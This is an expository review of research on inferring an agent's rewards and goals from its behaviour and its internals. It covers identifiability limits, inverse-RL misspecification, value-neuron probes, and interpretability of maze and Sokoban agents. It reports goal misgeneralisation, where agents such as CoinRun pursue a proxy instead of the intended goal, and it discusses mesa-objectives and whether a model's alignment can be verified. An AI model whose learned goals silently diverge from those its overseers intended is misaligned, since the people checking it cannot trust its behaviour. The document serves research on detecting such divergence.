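A machine trained on enough remarks like "the student underestimated the work" could learn to predict such judgements. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a remark is just another piece of behaviour. But the machine can't infer from behaviour alone that the remark is evidence of what the student wanted, since a planner that made people say such things whatever they wanted would also fit. Someone has to decide that the remarks count as evidence, which is also a normative assumption, though a much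 shorter one than a list of human biases.

Using human judgements would still leave the machine to decide whose to use, and when, because they vary so much. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann refuse to rely on people's own accounts of their motives. The assumptions people share also come from judging other people, so they might be a poor guide to a neural network's goals. Another appendix suggests examining the agent's algorithm instead, but this helps only an observer who knows what the algorithm's internal variables mean.

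### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn an agent's planner with only a few assumptions. They first assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because maximising R and minimising −R produce the same behaviour in all of them. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

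Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the standard method of calculating values. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network until it predicts the agent's behaviour when the rewards are known, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Their first algorithm learns the planner from tasks with known rewards and uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks. The second works without known rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to infer initial rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

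The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One was optimal and the other five had these biases:

- The naive agent puts too much weight on immediate rewards and doesn't foresee this, so it gives in to a small reward on the way to a larger one.
- The sophisticated agent has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
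- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident agent overestimates the chance that the most likely outcome will happen, and takes risks.
- The underconfident agent underestimates that chance, and makes long detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward this earned.

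| Method | Average over all 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near-optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
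| Exact planning, assuming near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one. Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network, since exact planning reached 98.1% with the optimal agent. But the exact planner is a correct model of that agent. Over all 12 agents, exact planning averaged only 71.9%, because it failed badly with most of the noisy ones.

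A helper could also score well just by knowing the best square, since it could go there and stay. Assuming optimality therefore worked fairly well for biased agents that eventually reached that square.

The fifth row demonstrates the no-free-lunch theorem in practice. The method with no starting assumption inferred rewards that were almost useless. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the method that started by assuming a near-optimal agent. It also predicted the naive, sophisticated, myopic and overconfident agents better. An auditor comparing the two methods only on how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

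A biased agent's behaviour can reveal more about its rewards than a rational agent's, but only to an observer who knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole regardless of which nearby reward is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its choice shows which one that is.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

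Nobody will ever have an exact model of how a person plans, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the observer assumes a behavioural model f and the agent actually follows g. The observer sees the behaviour g(R), where R is the true reward, and infers a reward R' such that f(R') = g(R). They call f robust to g if R' is always equivalent to R. They use two standards of equivalence, a lenient one that requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies and a strict one that requires them to rank all policies the same way.

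| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates, lenient standard | Errors it tolerates, strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; it fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Suppose an observer assumes that the corridor agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, but the agent actually stays in A 40% of the time and goes back from B 10% of the time. The observer infers advantages of −0.04 for staying and −0.22 for going back, when the true values are −0.09 and −0.19. The inferred best policy is still to walk out. But if the agent is a procrastinator that stays 60% of the time, the observer infers that staying is better than going by 0.04, and that the agent wants to remain in A. An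 observer using the Boltzmann model can therefore still infer the best policy when the agent makes occasional mistakes, but not when it makes the same mistake more than half the time.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, even by the lenient standard, except in trivial environments where actions make no difference. Suppose the observer assumes a rate of 0.5 and infers rewards of 0.91 for staying, 1 for entering B, 0.81 for going back and 2 for leaving. At that rate the advantages are −0.09 and −0.19, as observed. But at the agent's real rate of 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 9.1 under these rewards and walking out is worth 2.8. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. There are exceptions, such as when the observer knows that only one move has a reward, because the discount rate then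 doesn't affect which policy is best.

These standards treat a slightly wrong reward the same as a completely wrong one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead used one of the STARC distances described earlier to study when the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one. They concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the reward.

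The corridor shows how this can happen. If the prize is only 0.001 and β is 10, the agent goes back from room B 49.95% of the time. If leaving carries a penalty of 0.001 instead, it goes back 50.25% of the time. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and the distance between them is the maximum possible, yet the behaviour in room B differs by only 0.3 percentage points. This is an extreme case, because rewards this small leave the agent nearly indifferent and the distance doesn't depend on their size. It shows that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, not that large errors are typical. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models did lead to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

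### People who change their minds

A more realistic model of human planning doesn't necessarily make the reward easier to infer. Standard IRL gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Psychological experiments suggest that people's weights are closer to 1/(1 + kt), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100.

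Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home at any point 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

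"Optimal" can now mean several things. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy, Boltzmann-like version of each kind of behaviour, for environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential-based shaping. Two rewards are indistinguishable if the values the person assigns to actions differ only by an amount that depends on the state. Unlike ordinary shaping, the modified form depends on the environment's transitions and has no simple formula. They leave open the exact ambiguity for the resolute version.

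This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to help the person plan consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment that ends, every reward has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds for all three versions, unless the person discounts the first step by exactly γ.

In the gym example, a second naive person could have a reward of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. Both people value buying the membership at 1 when they start and exercising at −1 once they have bought it, so they behave identically and even make the same mistakes at the same rate. With an exponential discount rate of 0.9, the first person's best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. The second person's best plan is to buy the membership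 and go home. An observer who knew exactly how both plan still couldn't tell from their behaviour which one would benefit from being made to exercise.

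## What access to internals could settle in principle

Almost every result so far concerns an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. White-box access gives the observer more information, but it doesn't directly reveal a reward function, because someone can have a complete record of a calculation without knowing what the calculation is about.

### Three levels of knowledge

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces the policy, but not what its parts mean, as if every variable and function name in a program had been replaced with a random string. Structured white-box knowledge includes what the parts mean, for example that one module holds beliefs and another holds preferences.

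Suppose the corridor agent runs a small program. Table X lists where each action leads. Table Y has a 1 for leaving through the exit and a 0 for every other move. Routine Z adds up the discounted entries of Y along each route that X allows and outputs the first action on the route with the largest total. Someone with black-box knowledge knows only that the agent goes in both rooms. White-box knowledge adds the two tables and the routine. Structured white-box knowledge adds that X is a belief about the layout, Y is a reward function and Z is a planner.

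Full access to one level gives full knowledge of that level, at least in principle, but not of the next. Many algorithms fit one policy. The corridor agent's program could be a single line that outputs "go", or it could compute a fourth object and delete it unused. Many labellings also fit one algorithm. Armstrong considers simplicity a good guide from behaviour to algorithm, because it rules out pointless calculations, but a bad guide from algorithm to labels. The simplest labelling may treat "beliefs" and "preferences" as parts that only pass information along and call everything else the action selector, which is the indifferent planner again.

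Developers have white-box access to their networks because they have every parameter, but this access doesn't give them useful knowledge until someone works out what algorithm the parameters implement. Even then, several circuits may account for the same network.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why access to internals could help. Its result that behaviour can't identify a model's alignment applies to records of inputs and outputs from a limited set of tests. If the record also includes activations, two hypotheses that predict the same outputs may predict different activations, if they involve systematically different computations. The paper does not claim that this solves verification, or that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees.

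### Reading a value signal

A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy reveals its advantages to an observer who knows β, but does not reveal V. Suppose a researcher finds activations inside the agent that equal V in every state. Adding the two gives the action values,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

and the expected reward of each action follows:

expected R(s, a, S') = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(S')

This is a derivation from theorems of Skalse and colleagues, not an experimental finding. The value signal removes the ambiguity due to shaping.

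In the corridor, the original reward and the version shaped with a potential of 2 in room B produce the same policy, including the same mistakes. Room B has a different value under each reward, so an observer who could read that value inside the agent could tell the two rewards apart.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| V(A), from the signal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V(B), from the signal | 1 | −1 |
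| Reward for staying | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Reward for A to B | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Reward for going back | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 | −1.19 − 0.81 = −2 |
| Reward for leaving | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

The two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so the reading would not affect any plans for this corridor, though it would matter if the agent faced a deadline or discounted at a different rate. It could also save experiments. The observer needed a third corridor to tell the prize-seeking agent from the one that loses 0.1 for every action except "go" in room B. The penalised agent's values are −0.1 and 0, while the prize-seeker's are 0.9 and 1, so a reading in either room would distinguish them without the third corridor. The reading reveals more than any amount of observation in one environment, but compared with observation in many environments it only saves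 experiments.

Reading an agent's values can't resolve the ambiguity from S'-redistribution. On the slippery floor, an agent that gets 1 for arriving in room B and −4 for slipping has the same values as one that gets nothing either way. Some agents also compute a temporal difference (TD) error after each move, r + γV(s') − V(s), which is similar to the error in Q-learning. A researcher who could read both this error and V could subtract the value terms to get the reward for each outcome. The two agents' errors would differ by 1 after arriving and by 4 after slipping. However, TD errors are mainly useful for learning, and an agent that has finished learning need not compute them.

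Language models may contain signals of both kinds. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) report a small set of "value neurons" whose activations predict the value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons" whose activations encode TD errors. They also give causal evidence that the value neurons encode reward-related information. The derivation further requires that the signal be the value of whatever the model itself pursues, in known units, and that the model use it to choose its actions.

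### What the value reading takes for granted

A probe that predicts value may be detecting something that is only correlated with it. In the corridor, closeness to the exit rises and falls with V, and a network could use closeness for some other purpose, such as timing its movements.

Even a genuine value signal may have unknown units. Suppose it reads 0.9 in room A and 1 in room B, and the researcher knows only that V is k times the reading. The inferred rewards are then

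- 0.09(k − 1) for staying
- 0 for going from A to B
- 0.19(k − 1) for going back
- k for leaving.

Every k reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. Leaving is worth 2 if k = 2, −1 if k = −1, and nothing if k = 0, in which case the reward is the advantage function. The zero point matters too, because adding a constant to the values of both rooms is equivalent to shaping. A reading taken after the exit, where V must be zero, would fix the zero point. To fix the scale, the researcher needs a further fact, such as that staying earns nothing, which forces k to be 1.

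The signal must also guide the agent's actions, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where it doesn't. They trained an agent with PPO, which uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate returns. In their video game, CoinRun, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there or come back. The actual agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

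The critic's value function would therefore suggest a reward for touching the wall, while the actor's behaviour suggests a reward for moving right. Adding the critic's values to the actor's advantages would produce a reward function that matches neither of these rewards.

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with brains. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, tracks the value of different goods while a subject chooses between them. Yet *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the part of this region nearest the midline left such choices unchanged.

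Overwriting the signal directly tests whether the agent uses it to choose actions. If the corridor agent with β = 10 uses its value for room B to choose actions in room A, raising that value from 1 to 1.5 should raise the action value of "go" from 0.9 to 1.35. Staying should then fall from 29% of choices to about 0.5%, provided the agent doesn't also revise its value for room A. If nothing changes, the signal does not affect that choice.

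### Changing a stored reward

Researchers can also intervene on the algorithm to find out how an agent plans. In the corridor, an agent that wants the prize and plans the whole route behaves just like an agent that has no foresight and receives the advantages as immediate rewards. Suppose each agent stores its rewards as numbers, and a researcher adds 0.5 to the number for staying in room A.

The planner can now earn 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 by staying for ever, so returning from room B is now worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, more than the prize. The reward for staying also rises for the one-step agent, from −0.09 to 0.41, but that agent still has no reason to go back from room B because it ignores everything after its next move.

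| Agent | Room | Worth of "stay" or "back" | Worth of "go" | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A | 5 | 4.05 | stay |
| Planner | B | 4.5 | 1 | back |
| One-step | A | 0.41 | 0 | stay |
| One-step | B | −0.19 | 0 | go |

The planner changes its action in both rooms, while the one-step agent changes its action only in room A. This too is a derivation, and it depends on the size of the increase. With an increase of 0.1, both agents would stay when in room A and leave when in room B, because the planner turns back only if the increase exceeds 1/9.

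In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, observing behaviour shows what a planner does with one reward, and changing the reward shows what it does with another. An indifferent planner would not respond to the change, and a return-minimising planner would start staying only if the researcher lowered the number rather than raised it. But the test reveals more about the planner than about the reward. A planner with the shaped reward would respond exactly as one with the original reward does, because the added 0.5 has the same effect on both.

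An experimenter might not need to look inside the agent. Suppose the experimenter seals the exit, so that "go" in room B leaves the agent where it is without a prize, and the agent knows this. The planner then has no reason to prefer "go" to "stay" in room A, but the one-step agent keeps choosing "go" if its rewards are for the actions themselves. Observing the agents in both environments therefore distinguishes them as well as the intervention does. The intervention can reveal more than observing behaviour in every possible environment only if two accounts imply the same behaviour in all of them, as maximising a reward and minimising its negative do. In that case, it is unclear whether the two accounts describe different algorithms.

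### One algorithm, several labellings

Suppose a researcher looks inside the corridor agent and finds a table with −1 for leaving and 0 for everything else, and a routine that looks for the route with the smallest total. If the table is a reward function, the agent hates leaving but plans for the lowest reward. If it is a table of costs, the agent wants to leave and plans perfectly. Changing the entries would not show which description is right, because both describe the same program and predict the same response to every change. Most people would call the entries costs, relying on a sensible assumption from outside the program that an agent able to plan will usually plan for what it wants.

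Armstrong and Mindermann give a more human example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he has the tens. In this hand, the two possible rewards are exact negatives.

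The money-seeking Alice and the Bob-seeking Alice can each be written as a short program. The money-seeking program estimates the probability of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The Bob-seeking program estimates that probability from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone who reads the code can tell which Alice is which, but only if the variable names are accurate. If the variable called "probability of winning" in the Bob-seeking program is really the probability that Bob wins, then that Alice calls when she expects to win, which means she wants the money.

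In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how one could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour, and David Lewis asked how one could do it from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a version of this problem for AI, which is working out a network's beliefs and goals from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its surroundings. He stresses that finding a concept in the network isn't enough, because a network that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one as its goal.

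Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of what an internal state represents. Probes rely on the information principle, that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Interventions rely on the use principle, that a state represents what it leads the system to act on.

Both principles help to work out what Alice wants, up to a point. Suppose a researcher finds that the mystery variable rises when Bob bets confidently. The variable then looks like an estimate of Bob's chances, and if Alice calls when it is low, she appears to want the money. But some players think that confident opponents are usually bluffing. If Alice is one of them, the variable could be an estimate of her own chances, and she calls when she expects to lose. Her program would be the same in both cases, because the mistaken belief is combined with the opposite desire. The use principle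 doesn't rule this out, because it identifies what a system wants by what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, so the researcher must know the beliefs first. Chalmers accepts that theories based on use often leave many such cases undecided and that theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts. He thinks partial theories are probably possible, but leaves open whether a complete one is.

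Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would normally settle the matter. They add that people who judge Alice this way are already making many assumptions about how humans think.

The labels might also have to come from outside human vocabulary. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another, or whether an alien mind could use concepts that ours cannot express.

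### Structural assumptions

Armstrong uses the term "structural assumptions" for whatever restricts the possible labels. One example is that observations change beliefs quickly and preferences slowly, if at all.

Chalmers counts a thermostat as having representations and goals in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat might store the numbers 60 and 70 and turn on the heating because 60 is lower. The comparison alone doesn't show which number is the belief and which is the goal. If the first number changes with the room's temperature and the second stays fixed, the structural assumption makes the first a belief and the second a goal.

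The same assumption helps us interpret an agent that never leaves room A of the corridor. It may not want the prize, or it may believe that something is blocking the way to room B. If a researcher finds a number that changes when the agent sees the doorway open or close, that number is probably part of the agent's beliefs. The researcher could then correct it and see whether the agent heads for the exit.

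Assumptions of this kind exclude many absurd labellings, but no measurement confirms them. The observer still supplies the decisive premise, as when assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, but the premise has to cover less. A behavioural model must get the agent's mistakes right in every state, and small errors in it can lead to large errors in the reward. An assumption about how quickly beliefs change is much weaker, and a researcher can discover that no part of the agent satisfies it. It can also fail, because human preferences do change with experience, and one part of a network may store beliefs and preferences together. Armstrong leaves open whether a few assumptions would be enough to isolate human preferences, or whether those preferences are so entangled with beliefs and biases that even many examples wouldn't separate them.

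### Are preferences part of the agent?

A more radical objection is that the agent may not contain any preferences to find. An agent might have parameters a, b, c and d, and an onlooker might summarise them as "preferences" using some function f(a, b, c, d), although no part of the agent computes f. The preferences would then be like a chair's centre of gravity, which is calculated from the chair's parts but isn't one of them.

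One reply is that an observer's summary can still be accurate and useful. If the agent values the exit according to f, and this predicts how its behaviour changes when a researcher alters a or b, the summary describes something real about the agent. But this reply gives up part of the original hope, because a summary based on behaviour alone can't rule out anything that behaviour leaves open. f can do better only if it depends on internal facts that could differ while behaviour stayed the same, and if someone can justify choosing it over another function that gives a different answer.

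The same issue arises for the world models that Richens and colleagues recover from behaviour. *Math for AI safety* points out that their theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the recovered model, which could exist only as the observer's summary of the agent's behaviour.

Finding a part of the agent that matches a preference doesn't prove that the agent acts on that preference. A programmer could add a module that calculates "preferences" correctly and then deletes the result. A probe would still detect these preferences, even though they don't affect the agent's behaviour. Overwriting the result would reveal this, because the agent would behave the same way.

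Researchers can also probe an agent's internals without assuming a particular reward structure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this by looking for representations relevant to a goal. It also assesses the agent's actions against both the facts and the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. When an agent fails to reach an exit, a method like this could show that its internal map was wrong, without showing how much it valued reaching the exit.

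### Agents with no explicit reward or search

Some agents have no stored reward for anyone to read or change. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. Behaviour can't establish whether a system does this. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

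Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioural objective, which perfect IRL would recover, from the mesa-objective, which a trained optimiser uses in its search. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the trivial one of doing whatever it does, but it has no mesa-objective. They assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

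In the corridor, tracing the calculation could show that an agent outputs "go" without consulting the layout or any stored number. Its behaviour is compatible with wanting the prize, but the trace would rule out that it plans a route to the prize. The researcher could also predict that the agent will keep going after someone seals the exit. This is much harder to show in a large network, because failing to find a search doesn't prove there isn't one.

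Internals can also show which features of the world a rule responds to. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to go to red things. If a researcher found that the agent's turns depended on a detector for colour and not on one for shape, they could predict that the agent would ignore a blue door, without deciding whether it "wants" anything. A test with blue doors would also show this, but researchers would have to think of running it.

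An agent that stores the results of past learning falls between one that plans and one that follows a fixed rule. For example, a Q-learner that has finished training chooses the action with the largest value in its table for each room, without searching or storing any reward. Adding 0.5 to its entry for staying in room A raises that entry from 0.81 to 1.31, so the agent stays in room A. It still leaves from room B because it doesn't recalculate the entries there. The one-step agent responded the same way.

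An agent that changes only in room A may have no foresight and like each correct step, or it may be using what it once learned about how to reach the prize. Either way, it compares stored numbers and takes the action with the largest, and whether we call those numbers rewards or values is again a choice of label. Removing the prize and letting the agent keep learning could help distinguish the two cases. The Q-learner's entries would gradually fall towards zero, while an agent that liked the steps for their own sake would keep taking them.

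## Experiments on agents in mazes and games

Few trained networks contain anything a researcher would immediately recognise as a table of rewards. Experimenters have therefore mostly studied small agents whose possible goals they could list in advance. They could do this because they knew which features of the training environment always appeared together.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent from the previous section on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Because the coin was always beside the end wall, the agent's behaviour in training fits at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right.

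When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the training reward. In Amin and Singh's terms, the ambiguity about the agent's goal was experimental, because a new environment could remove it.

An agent's success rate alone is poor evidence of its goal, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same training collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

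More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

As the previous section described, the critic's values suggested that the agent's goal was the wall, but the agent went straight through it. A researcher who relied on the critic would have correctly ruled out the coin but then chosen the wrong one of the two remaining goals. A behavioural test exposed the error. Langosco and colleagues also had to design new situations to read the critic, because they needed images with the coin in places where it never appeared in training.

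Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of whether an agent has a goal, using only behaviour. The test compares the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward with the probability that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. They tried it on simulated paths through a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random, as if the policy had memorised a single route. The calculation assumes that every candidate reward is 1 in a single square and 0 elsewhere, and that the agent's mistakes are random. Without such assumptions, the degenerate planners and rewards of Armstrong and Mindermann would explain the paths equally well.

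Moving the coin is an obvious test to anyone who knows that it never moved in training, but other coincidences are harder to foresee. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An observer who had seen only the training mazes would have had little reason to suspect that the agent valued keys for their own sake.

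### Cheese and the top-right corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one that had trained only with cheese in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

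The study first measured the network's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some point. The network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and close to the fork, both in walking distance and in a straight line.

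The straight-line distance should not matter to an optimal agent, because only the number of steps affects the discounted reward, and walls can make a nearby square many steps away. The network may value cheese equally everywhere but detect it less reliably from far away, or it may value nearby cheese more. The regression can't distinguish a limit on perception from a difference in reward.

About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and picked out 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then overwrote these channels with activations from another maze and checked the most likely move at the fork. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

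The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese and something else. Mini and colleagues measured how much the same kind of overwriting changed the probabilities of all the network's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

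Most of the change from overwriting the cheese channels occurred even when the cheese stayed where it was. Mini and colleagues accept that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, although an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the network has a real choice.

In one intervention, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set it to a high value at a chosen position in one cheese channel, and the network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the network would take the direct route to the target. Over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, this figure was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Because these probabilities multiply over a route, a network with a probability of 0.647 at every step would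 complete ten steps without a wrong turn only 1.3% of the time, and one with 0.695 would do so 2.6% of the time. The edits worked less well for targets far from the path to the corner, and putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. Under the structural assumption that observations change beliefs quickly and preferences slowly, the channels look more like beliefs, because they change as soon as the cheese moves. Editing them makes the network act as though the cheese were somewhere else, but doesn't show how much the network values the cheese.

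Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and its moves were often the same as in a maze with no cheese. Adding it had no effect. If the vector measured the strength of a goal to reach cheese, we would expect adding it to make the network more likely to go for the cheese. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

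Mini and colleagues made a second vector from a pair of mazes, one of which had an open path that reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. They suggest that the network tracks how high a priority the corner is. That would be closer to a preference, but the vector might equally encode how far the open path extends, which is a belief about the maze.

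A tester without access to the activations could have moved or removed the cheese and got more reliable results than the edits did. The edits show part of how the network makes its choices, and they let someone redirect it without retraining. But they do not rule out any reward function that is consistent with the network's behaviour across all mazes.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level impossible, and a good player has to think ahead. Networks with a design called DRC play it well, and they solve more levels when they have extra time before their first move. This suggests planning, though a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. The designers' intended goal is clear, so the question here is about the network's planner, the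 process by which it chooses its moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no model of what its moves do. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board.

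Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". A probe given only the network's 32 activations for a square did far better than one given the corresponding part of the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the plan decoded from its network predicted its later actions more accurately.

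To test whether the network used these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They then edited its memory, adding the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and a direction that led into the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route, with random directions as a comparison.

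| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The success rates of the random directions had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the box result in the first layer is weak evidence. The result in the third layer is much clearer. The network also became able to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as its plans became decodable. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct, consisting of examples in which a decoded plan runs into an obstacle and a different one replaces it.

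Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network and found that they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and classified 59 as "path channels". In one of these, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

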